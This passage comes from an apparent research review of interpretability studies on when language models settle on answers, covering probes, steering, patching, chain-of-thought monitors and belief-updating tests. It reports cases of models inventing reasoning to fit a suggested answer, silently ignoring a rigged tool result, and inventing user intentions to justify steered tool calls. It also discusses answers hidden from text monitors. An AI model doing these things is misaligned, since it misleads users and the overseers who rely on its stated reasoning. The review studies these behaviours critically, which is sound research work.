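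In the same test on logical deduction, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B still gave all 50 of the correct answers tested when their reasoning was removed, but the probes' AUC was only about 0.7. The test included only questions the models had already answered correctly, which may have been the easier ones. Even so, the models could apparently reach these answers from the question alone, in a way the probes mostly failed to detect.

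The form of the answer may matter as much as direct-answer accuracy. Every anachronism question depends on a single concept, such as impossibility, so one direction can work for all of them, whereas an option letter means something different in each question. That could be why Sosis's probes failed on CommonsenseQA, even though forced answers there often matched the final ones, and why Han and colleagues could not read the coming letter at the end of an MMLU prompt. A model that can answer without writing out its reasoning may still hold its answer in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

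### Early decisions in small reasoning models

Esakkiraja and colleagues studied a different decision in two small models with reasoning training, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Each prompt contained a request and descriptions of some tools, and the model could call a tool or reply in words. On the When2Call and BFCL benchmarks, a linear probe predicted this choice before the first reasoning token with an AUC above 0.9. The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then nearly perfect by the end. The early and final readings agreed more than 80% of the time, so most of these decisions seem not to have changed during the reasoning.

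The steering vector was again a difference of averages, taken from the activations just before the reasoning. At the strongest setting, it reversed the decision in these shares of 100 examples:

| Model and benchmark | From calling a tool to not calling | From not calling to calling |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
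| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

As a control, the researchers steered with a direction that separates true from false in an unrelated logic task, and no decisions changed. This control is more demanding than a random vector because the direction is itself meaningful.

Steering probably worked partly through the written reasoning. When steered, Qwen3-4B switched to calling a tool in 29% of When2Call cases with its reasoning mode off, against 62% with the mode on. In one example, a user asks the model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool sets the volume. Without steering, the model explains that it can't play music. With steering, its reasoning leads it to set the volume to 100. Two other language models classified the steered responses and agreed on the type of behaviour for 58 of the 62 new tool calls. In 53 of those, the steered model had invented facts or user intentions to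 justify the call.

The probe might be detecting information in the prompt about whether the tools suit the request, rather than a decision. Esakkiraja and colleagues also steered the model while it was reading the prompt, so they may have changed its understanding of the request. Their results are strong evidence that the model uses this direction, but they do not settle whether it decided before it began reasoning.

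If the early state is a leaning and not a final decision, reasoning should sometimes overturn it. *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) describes a possible case. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs, although the car has to be there to be washed. Jo also used an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, including five of the six in which the model went on to recommend driving.

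This evidence is preliminary. It comes from one question and few runs, and Jo did not change any activations. The oracle was also unreliable. When the model was already writing a recommendation to walk, the oracle identified that answer from the activations in 2 of 16 cases with one wording of the question and in 11 with another. The oracle usually answered "drive" on Jo's comparison prompts, but those were about unrelated subjects, so the "walk" readings may reflect the short distance in the question rather than a choice by the model.

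### Moving a state out of the chain of thought

Patching can test what the activations in a chain of thought contribute. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, gave each GSM8K problem to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B twice, once asking for steps and once for the answer alone. They then replaced the last activation of the answer-only prompt with the activation of a single token from the chain of thought, and let the model continue.

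Without patching, the models answered 8.7% and 19.8% of the problems correctly from the answer-only prompt. At least one patch produced the right answer for over 99% of the problems, including most of those where the chain had gone wrong. But the researchers tried nearly every token of the chain at about half the layers, or more than two thousand patches per problem, so one success among them is weak evidence.

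The content of the patches mattered. When Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced successful patches in Llama with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still worked. But the patches did not necessarily contain an answer. Llama was right 62.5% of the time when a patch led it to write out full reasoning, compared with 10.8% when it wrote only a final answer. Many of the successful patches probably restarted the reasoning that the prompt had forbidden, which would also explain why patches from early in the chain worked more often.

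Two of the three researchers extended the test to 25 tasks in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. On average, 17% of the patched states in Llama and 28% in Qwen gave the right answer. Without any patch, the models averaged 46% and 52% on the same tasks, so a typical patch made the answer worse. On yes-or-no tasks, a patch can also succeed by luck, and in Qwen nearly half did.

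Patched states succeeded more often than the unpatched prompt only on GSM8K and a second arithmetic task. On GSM8K, 26% of patched states succeeded in Llama and 30% in Qwen, compared with about 9% and 20% without patching. At least there, states from the chain supplied something the model lacked when it had to answer immediately.

The researchers then built a direction for each question by averaging the states that had produced the right answer and subtracting half the average of the states that had not. They turned the last activation of the answer-only prompt to point in that direction. Average accuracy rose to 85% in Llama and 86% in Qwen, compared with 69% and 77% with a chain of thought, and the models wrote only about 19 tokens per question.

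However, the researchers sorted the states using the correct answers. On a multiple-choice question, this could simply select states that favour the right letter, so the 85% does not measure what the model knew. The directions were also specific to each question. Averaging them over a task removed the gain, so they were not a general signal to reason more carefully.

The researchers also tried to predict each question's direction from the answer-only prompt, without using the chain. Accuracy stayed about the same as when the model answered directly. One failed attempt is weak evidence, but it fits Kudo and colleagues' finding that the final answer in arithmetic depended on activations in the chain rather than in the question.

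## Large reasoning models: when the answer becomes readable

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, nearly fifty times as many as the largest model in Sosis's study, and it writes long chains of thought. Boppana and colleagues studied it alongside GPT-OSS 120B, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI has published. They examined when the answer becomes readable in a long chain, and whether the text has revealed it by then.

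### Three ways to predict the same answer

Both models answered two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU that covers 57 subjects, and many of its questions need only recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, which usually take several steps of reasoning.

Boppana and colleagues used three methods to predict the model's final choice from each point in the chain. The first was an attention probe on the activations up to that point. The second was forced answering, in which they ended the reasoning at that point, wrote the beginning of the answer and compared the probabilities of the four letters. The third, their baseline, was a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that read the text so far. They call it the monitor. They told it to look for signs of a preference, such as "this seems correct", and to ignore mere mentions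 of an option, so its accuracy shows how much the text had revealed about the final choice.

The researchers trained the probes on MMLU-Redux and used them on GPQA-Diamond unchanged. On new MMLU-Redux questions, averaged over all points in R1's chains, the best probe of each kind scored as follows, where chance was about 28%:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Attention probe | 88.0% |
| Single-token linear probe | 31.9% |
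| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.2% |

The single-token result weakens Sosis's evidence that small chat models lack early answers, though it does not show that they had any.

Boppana and colleagues take the random-label result as evidence that their attention probe reads the answer rather than working it out itself. This evidence is weak because random labels follow no rule, so training on them cannot help any probe, however powerful, with new questions.

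### Easy and hard questions

On MMLU-Redux, the probes and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the reasoning in both models, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. R1's probes did better than chance even while the model was processing the question. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and generally improved together as the reasoning continued.

Boppana and colleagues call the pattern on the easy questions *performative* reasoning: the model is already confident in an answer but keeps writing without revealing it. To measure this, they compared how fast the probe and the monitor improved over the chain:

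gap = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

If the whole chain counts as length 1, and the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 100% while the monitor's rises steadily from 20% to 100%, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8, so the gap is 0.6. If both rise from 30% to 90%, the gap is 0.

| Model and questions | Gap between probe and monitor | Gap between forced answers and monitor |
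|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is very sharp in R1 but less so in GPT-OSS, where the gap on hard questions is still about half the gap on easy ones.

The gap compares slopes, so it can be near zero even when the text does not disclose everything. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the slopes would be equal and the gap would be 0. On GPQA-Diamond, the probes and forced answers stayed somewhat ahead of the monitor.

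The accuracy curves are also averages over many questions, so they can rise gradually even if the answer appears suddenly, at a different point in each chain. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) has the same limitation. It cut chains short at ten points and measured the probability of the answer the model gave after the full chain. In nearly all the models, the average probability kept rising towards the end of the chain. This is good evidence that the models used their reasoning, but it doesn't show whether the answer formed slowly or suddenly in any one chain.

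### Smaller models trained on R1's output

Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux experiment on four smaller models, which DeepSeek had made by training Qwen2.5 models on R1's output. They left out GPQA-Diamond because it was too difficult for these models.

| Model | Attention probe accuracy, averaged over the chain |
|---|---|
| 1.5B | 55.4% |
| 7B | 64.5% |
| 14B | 71.8% |
| 32B | 73.4% |
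| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 88.0% |

In the 1.5B model, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Reasoning training of this kind therefore does not guarantee that a probe can read the answer early. The curves for the 7B, 14B and 32B models had similar shapes, staying flat for most of the chain and rising late, although their averages differed by up to nine points. R1's probe was accurate almost immediately.

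Larger models have learned more of the facts that MMLU-Redux tests, so probes can find more early answers in them. But R1 was also trained with reinforcement learning, while the other models were only trained to imitate its output. The probes were also harder to train on two of the smaller models. For the 14B model, the probes failed at most layers, possibly because training was unstable. The increase from 73% to 88% therefore doesn't isolate the effect of size.

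### Do reconsiderations mark a change of belief?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me reconsider". These words are misleading if the model's internal estimate doesn't change when it writes them. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark every step in which a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden insight. They then separated the high-confidence responses, in which the probe's confidence in its answer stayed at or above 90% throughout. On MMLU-Redux, 215 of R1's 522 responses were high-confidence.

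In R1's high-confidence responses, 2.0% of reasoning steps were marked, compared with 4.5% in its other responses. For GPT-OSS, the rates were 5.3% and 9.6%. The paper's abstract describes such steps as occurring "almost exclusively" where the probes show large shifts in belief, but a roughly twofold difference doesn't support that. Difficulty alone could also explain the difference. An easy question may produce both high probe confidence and fewer second thoughts, even if no particular second thought reflects a change inside the model.

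Timing would be better evidence. The researchers looked for steps where the probability of the leading answer changed by 20%, and checked whether a marked step followed within the next ten. For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift on MMLU-Redux, but not on GPQA-Diamond. In GPT-OSS, the words sometimes appeared to come before the shift. The results also changed substantially with the window size and the threshold, so they do not establish any regular order.

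In one case, R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence did not change. In another, R1 was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3. The probe first leaned towards the option that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model discussed the options. At step 38, the model identified a difference between the two versions of the language, and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time. If the probe is reading a belief, the second case is an example of tracking, because the model held an answer and then revised it for a good reason.

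Much of R1's text came after the probe could already predict its answer, even on hard questions. On MMLU-Redux, stopping R1 when the probe reached 95% confidence and using the probe's prediction as the answer saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80% saved half the tokens and also kept 97% of the accuracy. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond.

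### The sentence at which the answer settles

Scalena and colleagues looked for that point in each chain separately. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-26B on competition mathematics (MATH-500 and the harder AIME 2025), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and GPQA-Diamond. They forced an answer after every sentence, with words such as "Therefore, the final answer is". If pᵢ is the probability of the model's most likely next token after sentence i, the *commitment boundary* is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

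i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Every chain has a largest rise in confidence, so finding one does not show that the rise was sudden. But in GPT-OSS-20B's chains on MATH-500, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, and confidence was mostly close to either its level without any reasoning or its final level.

Gemma often reached the boundary after 13 to 23% of the chain, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%. After the boundary, the model's confidence never fell back below the midpoint between its starting and final levels, but sentences that opened with words such as "wait" and "but" were about as common as before it. This fits the results for R1, since chains about difficult questions may contain more hedging overall while the rate of hedging stays steady within each chain.

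Before the boundary, the models sometimes gave a different answer with high confidence. Scalena and colleagues call these answers *mid-guesses* and interpret them as hypotheses that the model considers and later revises. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, chains with mid-guesses were more than twice as long as chains without them, and different chains for the same problem shared most of their mid-guesses.

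Some mid-guesses may be intermediate results. If a model is stopped after "7 × 12 = 84" in the pens problem, it could easily give 84 as its final answer because that is the last number it wrote. Every chain would produce the same "guess", and longer problems would produce more such guesses. The shared mid-guesses are therefore weak evidence that the model had considered 84 as an answer.

### Changing numbers before and after the boundary

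In another test, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's chains on AIME 2025, adding or subtracting up to 5. In one condition, they kept only the chain up to the boundary and changed numbers in it. In the other, they kept the whole chain and changed only numbers after the boundary. In both conditions, they then made the model answer.

| Numbers changed | Answer survives, changes before the boundary | Answer survives, changes after the boundary |
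|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The text before the boundary clearly matters more, but the comparison is uneven. The model could still read the intact calculation in the second condition, but only the damaged one in the first. When half the later numbers were wrong, 28% of the answers changed, which would not have happened if the model ignored the text after the boundary. The later text can therefore change an answer it contradicts, even though it adds little when it agrees.

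Scalena and colleagues also trained attention probes to recognise whether the model had no guess, a mid-guess or its final answer. Probes trained on MATH-500 usually detected the boundary on the other datasets too, though often a little late. For GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, one early-stopping method based on the probes kept 98% of the accuracy and used 26% fewer tokens. Stopping at a fixed fraction of the chain did worse, but the researchers did not test a classifier that reads only the text. The probes may therefore be detecting that the model has just written a result.

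### Task difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues conclude that performative reasoning depends on the difficulty of the question. Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more. Part of the disagreement comes from the chains they studied.

Scalena and colleagues excluded every chain for which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. They also required the chain to raise the probability of the correct answer by at least 0.5. Finally, they dropped chains in which two different answers began with the same token, such as 49 and 420, because their measure of confidence could not distinguish such answers. This last rule removed about 9% of chains overall but 57% of Gemma's chains on AIME 2025.

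These exclusions make sense for a study of what reasoning contributes, but they remove the easy questions on which R1's early answers appeared, which also removes much of the variation in difficulty. Almost all the remaining chains end in the right answer, so the study provides little evidence about how a model settles on a wrong one.

The two studies also measure different things. Suppose a model states its answer as soon as it has one and then checks it for two pages. The monitor would detect the answer as early as the probe does, so Boppana and colleagues would find no gap, while Scalena and colleagues would find an early boundary. The boundary's position also depends on how long a model keeps checking. A model that settles on an answer after 300 tokens has its boundary at 50% if it stops at 600 tokens and at 20% if it stops at 1,500. Gemma's early boundary could mean that it finds answers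 quickly or that it checks them for longer.

Some results in each study also support the other's conclusion. On GPQA-Diamond, Boppana and colleagues measured a gap of 0.227 for GPT-OSS and 0.012 for R1, a large difference between models on the same questions. GPT-OSS-20B's boundary varied by 25 percentage points, more than the 20 points between its earliest position and Gemma's latest. Both factors probably matter, and neither study varied one across a wide range while holding the other fixed.

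### Defining commitment without a probe

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, proposed an exact definition for questions with a fixed set of answers. At each token, they calculate the probability that the model would continue with a phrase giving each answer, such as "Verdict: yes" or "Verdict: no". For a yes-or-no question, the model's preference is

δ = log P(yes phrases) − log P(no phrases)

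so that the share of probability on "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−δ)). The *onset* is the first token at which a simple program can read the answer from the text. The *commitment time* is the first token before the onset at which the model favours its eventual answer with |δ| of at least 2, or 88%, and never switches again. The *lead* is the number of tokens between the two.

This definition needs no training labels and refers to the answer the model will give, whether or not that answer is correct. It also does not rely on agreement between continuations, which was guaranteed here because the model always picked its most probable next token.

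In the tests, Qwen3-4B-Instruct filled in a five-line form. In one task, it added four numbers and said whether the total was even. The lead averaged 17 tokens, with the onset at about token 43. In another task, it compared two sums, and the lead was 31 tokens out of 37. In eight of these comparisons, the model committed early to a wrong answer.

The commitment time must come before the onset, so the lead is always positive where it exists, and only its length is informative. In the first task, the model wrote "parity = even" or "parity = odd" on the line before the verdict. The median lead was 10 tokens, which probably reaches back only to the end of the line with the total. The model may typically have committed only after the text had made the answer obvious. Its early preferences were unstable, since δ changed sign about four times per response on average before settling.

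Zhang and colleagues say they do not measure belief in general, because δ depends on the phrases they chose. When they steered the activations to change δ, it moved by an average of at most about 0.12, compared with a typical margin of 2.6, and no final answers changed.

### Evidence from closed models

Companies keep the weights of most of their strongest models private, so outside researchers cannot read the activations. Anthropic has examined some of its own Claude models, mainly in detailed case studies.

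Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continues "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the model writes the second line, and suppressing "rabbit" there changes both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Injecting "rabbit" or "green" at the line break of 25 other poems made the next line end in that word 70% of the time. In the carrot couplet, the intervention worked only at the line break. A probe reading any other single token could easily miss a plan stored this way.

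The same model can also write reasoning to fit an answer. It had to find cos(23423), which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply the result by 5. When the user suggested that the answer was 4, the model divided 4 by 5 internally and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. A different suggestion led to a different invented value. When the model instead had to find the square root of 0.64, which it can calculate, it got the right result whatever the user suggested. Here an expected answer did shape the chain of thought, but it came from the prompt, not from the model's own estimate.

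Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). They judged a description by how closely the rebuilt activation matched the original. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions at the line break of the same couplet mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited a description to be about a mouse, turned the edit into a steering vector and applied it at the line break. The rhyme changed to match about half the time.

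In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate method, which traces how features influence the output, found that features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was reading the problem and influenced the reported answer more than the tool's result did.

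However, the descriptions can be wrong. Some of them quoted phrases that were not in the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust general themes and repeated claims more than details. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also reports that the method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, so applying it to every token of a long transcript is impractical. It is better suited to checking a few important moments than to following a belief through a whole chain.

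### An answer already chosen, or one that is easy to work out

An attention probe can predict an answer that the model has not yet chosen. Suppose R1 judges four options separately as it reads them and marks only B as plausible. The probe's scoring vector can learn to give most of the weight to the plausible option, and the rest of the probe can then read that option's letter. The probe would predict B with high confidence even though R1 had not compared the options. A single-token probe cannot select among tokens in this way, which may partly explain why it failed on R1.

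Forced answering does not rule this out, because the model could make the comparison after the interruption. Testing the probe on questions the model gets wrong, as Han and colleagues did with Qwen3-8B, does not rule it out either. If the model marks a false option as plausible, both the probe and the model's eventual answer will reflect that mistake. Cox and colleagues interpret their probes in a similar way.

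Plausibility marks would still favour one answer over the others, so they count as a belief about the answer in a weak sense. Someone monitoring the text faces the same problem either way, since the answer is available before the text reveals it. The difference matters more for tracking, because the model cannot revise marks stored over the question, where the activations stay fixed. A revision has to appear at later tokens, as it seems to in the Python example, although by then the text also contained the correction. Boppana and colleagues did not change any activations, so their experiment cannot show which of these states R1 uses.

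"Performative" may also be too strong a word for text that follows an early answer. Checking an answer can still be useful when the model is 90% likely to keep it. When R1 was stopped early at the 95% threshold on MMLU-Redux, it skipped two thirds of the text but lost about 3% of its accuracy, so the skipped text had a small benefit.

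## Whether stated probabilities move as the evidence requires

Researchers can ask a model for a probability, show it more evidence or let it reason, and then ask again. The stated probabilities may not match the model's internal state, but they should still change as a rational person's would. This test doesn't require a probe, so researchers can run it on closed models, and one version works even when nobody knows the right answer.

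### Updates that average out to zero

Suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of becoming law. A committee votes on it tomorrow, and the forecaster thinks approval and rejection are equally likely. Here are two ways the forecaster might plan to react:

| | After approval | After rejection | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent plan | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Incoherent plan | 85% | 65% | 75% |

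Under the incoherent plan, the estimate rises whatever the committee does. Someone who expects to believe 75% tomorrow has no good reason to say 60% today. The coherent plan satisfies the *martingale property*, which requires the expected future belief to equal the present one:

E[b later | b now] = b now

A small rise may still be likely if a less likely but larger fall balances it. Bayes' rule guarantees this balance if the agent's own probabilities also describe how likely each piece of evidence is.

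Unlike conditionalization, the property is also a reasonable standard for a chain of thought, where no new evidence arrives. If a model can predict that ten more lines of reasoning would raise its estimate, it should raise the estimate now. But the standard is easy to meet, since a model that always answered 60%, whatever it read, would satisfy it.

### Leaning further the same way

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used the property to look for *belief entrenchment*, in which reasoning pushes a belief further in the direction it already leaned. They compared the belief before and after each step of reasoning and fitted a line:

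b after − b before = β₀ + β₁ · b before + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. If beliefs of 20%, 50% and 80% become 17%, 50% and 83%, the average change is zero but the score is 0.1. A coherent reasoner should score about zero, but so would a model that raised every belief by ten points, because that drift would affect only β₀.

The questions came from three sources: forecasting sites, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. With no system prompt and an instruction to think step by step, the scores were:

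| Model | Forecasting | Reddit opinions | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.002 | 0.067 | 0.073 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.021 | 0.050 | 0.068 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.034 | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.076 | 0.121 | 0.101 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.035 | 0.142 | 0.089 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.018 | 0.104 | 0.082 |

With two other system prompts included, 51 of the 54 scores for chains of thought were positive. Each score describes a single step, so even small scores can compound over a chain of thought. On the Reddit questions the average was 0.103. If that held for ten steps, two beliefs that began 10 points apart would end up 27 points apart on average. In forecasting, where the average was 0.037, they would end up 14 points apart. The paper's abstract lists forecasting among the domains most prone to entrenchment, but forecasting ranks lowest in its results.

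A system prompt with instructions to argue only for their existing belief doubled the models' average forecasting score, from 0.031 to 0.062. Another, with instructions to consider that they might be wrong, lowered the score to 0.018. Neither prompt had such a consistent effect in the other two domains.

DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that differed clearly from the rest. It has the same size and base model as DeepSeek-V3, but only R1 was built around reasoning training. R1 scored lower, which is better, than V3 in eight of nine comparisons. This suggests that reasoning training helps, but the evidence comes from one pair of models, and He and colleagues say they did not study such training systematically.

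Entrenchment was correlated with worse forecasts. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. For chains of thought on forecasting questions, the fitted line gave a Brier score slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of zero and above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. The correlation remained after the researchers controlled for the model and the prompt, but it may not be causal. The paper's limitations section reports no such correlation for the conference papers.

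The probabilities in this study came from GPT-4o, not from the models that wrote the reasoning. GPT-4o read each chain and estimated a probability after every step. Its instructions asked for its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", and the starting belief was also its own. The scores may therefore show how one-sided text changes GPT-4o's estimates rather than how the reasoning changed the beliefs of the model that wrote it. Two human raters agreed well with GPT-4o on about 20 problems (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but they were also judging from the text. Random error in GPT-4o's estimates is a less likely explanation for the positive scores, because an estimate that is too high by chance makes the next change look like a fall, which pushes the score below zero.

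### Confident answers that survive the reasoning

Measuring the starting belief from the model itself avoids the problem of the judge. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) used the probabilities a model gives to the answer options before any reasoning. They measured the strength of each belief by how unevenly the model spread its probability across the options. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama3-8B and OLMo2-7B, none of which had reasoning training.

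When Mistral-7B began with a strong belief about a CommonsenseQA question, the chain of thought usually didn't change whether its answer was right. The chains for these questions were shorter, contained fewer reasons against the other options, and more often supported the initial answer, as judged by a vote of four other language models. When the initial belief was weak, the answer changed more often and depended more on the quality of the reasoning.

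Wan and colleagues call this confirmation bias and use it to explain why a chain of thought helps most in mathematics, where the models' initial beliefs are weaker. A chain of thought raised Llama3-8B's accuracy on algebra problems from 29.1% to 48.0%, while it lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 71.1% to 69.0%. But OLMo2-7B gained 14 points on CommonsenseQA, so the type of task can't be the whole explanation.

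A strong belief that survives reasoning is not a bias in itself. By the martingale property, an agent that is 95% confident can have at most a 10% chance of later falling to 50% or below:

0.95 ≤ 0.5p + 1 × (1 − p), so p ≤ 0.1

Most confident answers should survive reasoning even without bias. Confidently wrong answers survived too, which is better evidence of bias, but this would also happen if the model started out overconfident and its reasoning turned up nothing new. Easy questions might also produce both high confidence and short, one-sided explanations. Separating these possibilities would require comparing the average change in belief with the starting belief, as the Martingale Score does. The study does show that the model's initial leaning predicts what its chain of thought will argue, which fits Cox and colleagues' finding that chat models often have an answer before they begin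 reasoning.

### When the correct belief is known

None of this evidence shows how far a belief should have moved. AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that Grok-4 changed its stance on political questions more than a quarter of the time after exposure to 80,000 words of conservative political philosophy. The change might be gullibility or a fair response to good arguments, and nobody can calculate how much change the arguments justified.

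In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's belief stayed consistent as the context grew. They wrote multiple-choice questions on which any option is correct, so that skill at the task could not be mistaken for consistency. Size alone did not make models more consistent, but further pretraining on code and mathematics did. Models with that extra pretraining also made more logical errors.

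The opposite approach is to build a small world in which a program can compute the correct belief at every turn. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with the BeliefTrack benchmark in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*. In one of its two tasks, a hidden rule labels triples of numbers, and the model must list every candidate rule that still fits the labels. For example, the candidates might be "the numbers ascend", "the sum is above 10" and "the range is at most 5".

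| Evidence so far | Rules that still fit |
|---|---|
| (3, 8, 1) is a No | ascending; range at most 5 |
| (−1, 7, 8) is a Yes | ascending |
| Correction: (3, 8, 1) was a Yes | sum above 10 |

After the correction, the model has to drop the only rule it had left and bring back one it had eliminated. The other task applies the same idea to finding the fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings.

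The benchmark counts three kinds of failure: changing the list when new evidence is redundant, failing to revise it after a correction, and being swayed by irrelevant remarks, such as an appeal to authority. The last column below shows results for Qwen3.5-9B after reinforcement learning on the rule task only.

| Failure | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-9B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: redundant evidence | 99.0% | 47.0% | 6.0% |
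| Rules: correction | 98.0% | 60.0% | 8.0% |
| Rules: irrelevant remarks | 97.0% | 83.7% | 18.6% |
| Circuits: redundant evidence | 99.0% | 43.2% | 20.0% |
| Circuits: correction | 98.0% | 62.7% | 21.4% |
| Circuits: irrelevant remarks | 97.0% | 95.4% | 34.9% |

These rates can overstate how often a single run fails, because a case counts as failed if any of three runs fails. At a rate of 47%, between 16% and 47% of single runs could have failed. In a pilot on 135 rule problems with irrelevant remarks, larger models also made errors, at rates of 46.7% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 31.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 20.0% for GPT-5.2. Newer models have since overtaken all three.

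The training rewarded the overlap between the model's list and the correct one, measured as the number of rules in both lists divided by the number in either. The improvement carried over to circuits and to irrelevant remarks, which the training never included. Scores on general tests barely changed. Simply telling Qwen3.5-9B how to keep track of the evidence did not work, and its failures on corrections to the rules rose from 60% to 69%. The gains come from practice at this skill, so they do not show that ordinary reasoning training would have the same effect.

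When Xu and colleagues stopped the conversation and asked a model without the extra training to rank all the candidates, it sometimes put first a correct hypothesis that it had left off its reported list. Asking about the same evidence in two ways produced different beliefs, and we can't tell from the replies alone which of them, if either, the model held before the question.

### Coherent answers without a stored belief

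A model can also give a coherent series of answers by reading its earlier ones. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, one letter per line, and recorded the probability of each option before every new answer. The only new information between answers was the model's own replies. If those replies were draws from a fixed belief, the average probability of each option would be the same at every position.

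On a CommonsenseQA question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift shrank when the researchers first put five "seed" answers in the prompt, each sampled separately from the model. Fine-tuning the model to match its early probabilities to its later ones also reduced the drift.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true" belief that it cannot reach immediately. Their accuracy figures for Llama make this doubtful:

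| Method | CommonsenseQA | AI2-ARC (science) | TinyMMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 78.0% | 80.5% | 61.2% |
| Repeated answers, no seeds | 50.0% | 62.6% | 46.0% |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 78.0% | 80.7% | 61.2% |

Without seeds, the repeated answers were far less accurate than a single direct answer, so letting them stabilize did not reveal what the model knew. Adding seeds restored the accuracy, but the seeds are direct answers that the model could read and repeat. Coherence did not guarantee good calibration. With fine-tuning, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 10.7 to 6.7 points on CommonsenseQA with five seeds, but rose from 12.5 to 19.4 points on AI2-ARC with one seed.

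Kim and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation for the settling: the model's earlier answers give it a summary of its own uncertainty. A classic example from probability theory shows that such feedback is enough. An urn starts with one red and one black ball, and each ball drawn at random is returned with another of the same colour. After one draw, the share of red is equally likely to be ⅔ or ⅓, which averages to the original ½. At every later draw, too, the expected share after the draw equals the share before it, so the share of red satisfies the martingale property exactly. It also eventually settles, although nothing in the urn at the start represented the value it would settle on. A model that picked each answer in proportion to the answers already on the page would behave in the same way without having any belief about the question.

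A model can also repeat a statement from its prompt without firmly believing it. Anthropic published tests of whether models treat a newly introduced fact like one learned in pretraining. Training on synthetic documents often made them do so, but stating the fact in a prompt did not.

A guessing game tests directly for a belief that the model has not written down. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), a model secretly picked one number from a list and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked in a separate copy of the conversation which number it had picked. The number changed from turn to turn unless the context contained it. The model's yes-or-no answers can still be consistent, because several numbers usually fit the answers so far and the model only has to find one of them when asked.

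## Tracking a story's facts and what its characters believe

Tracking a story is easier than the guessing game, where the model had to remember a number that was not in its text. All of a story's facts are in the text, so the model only has to keep track of them. Researchers also know the correct belief at each point, so they can check the model's version against it.

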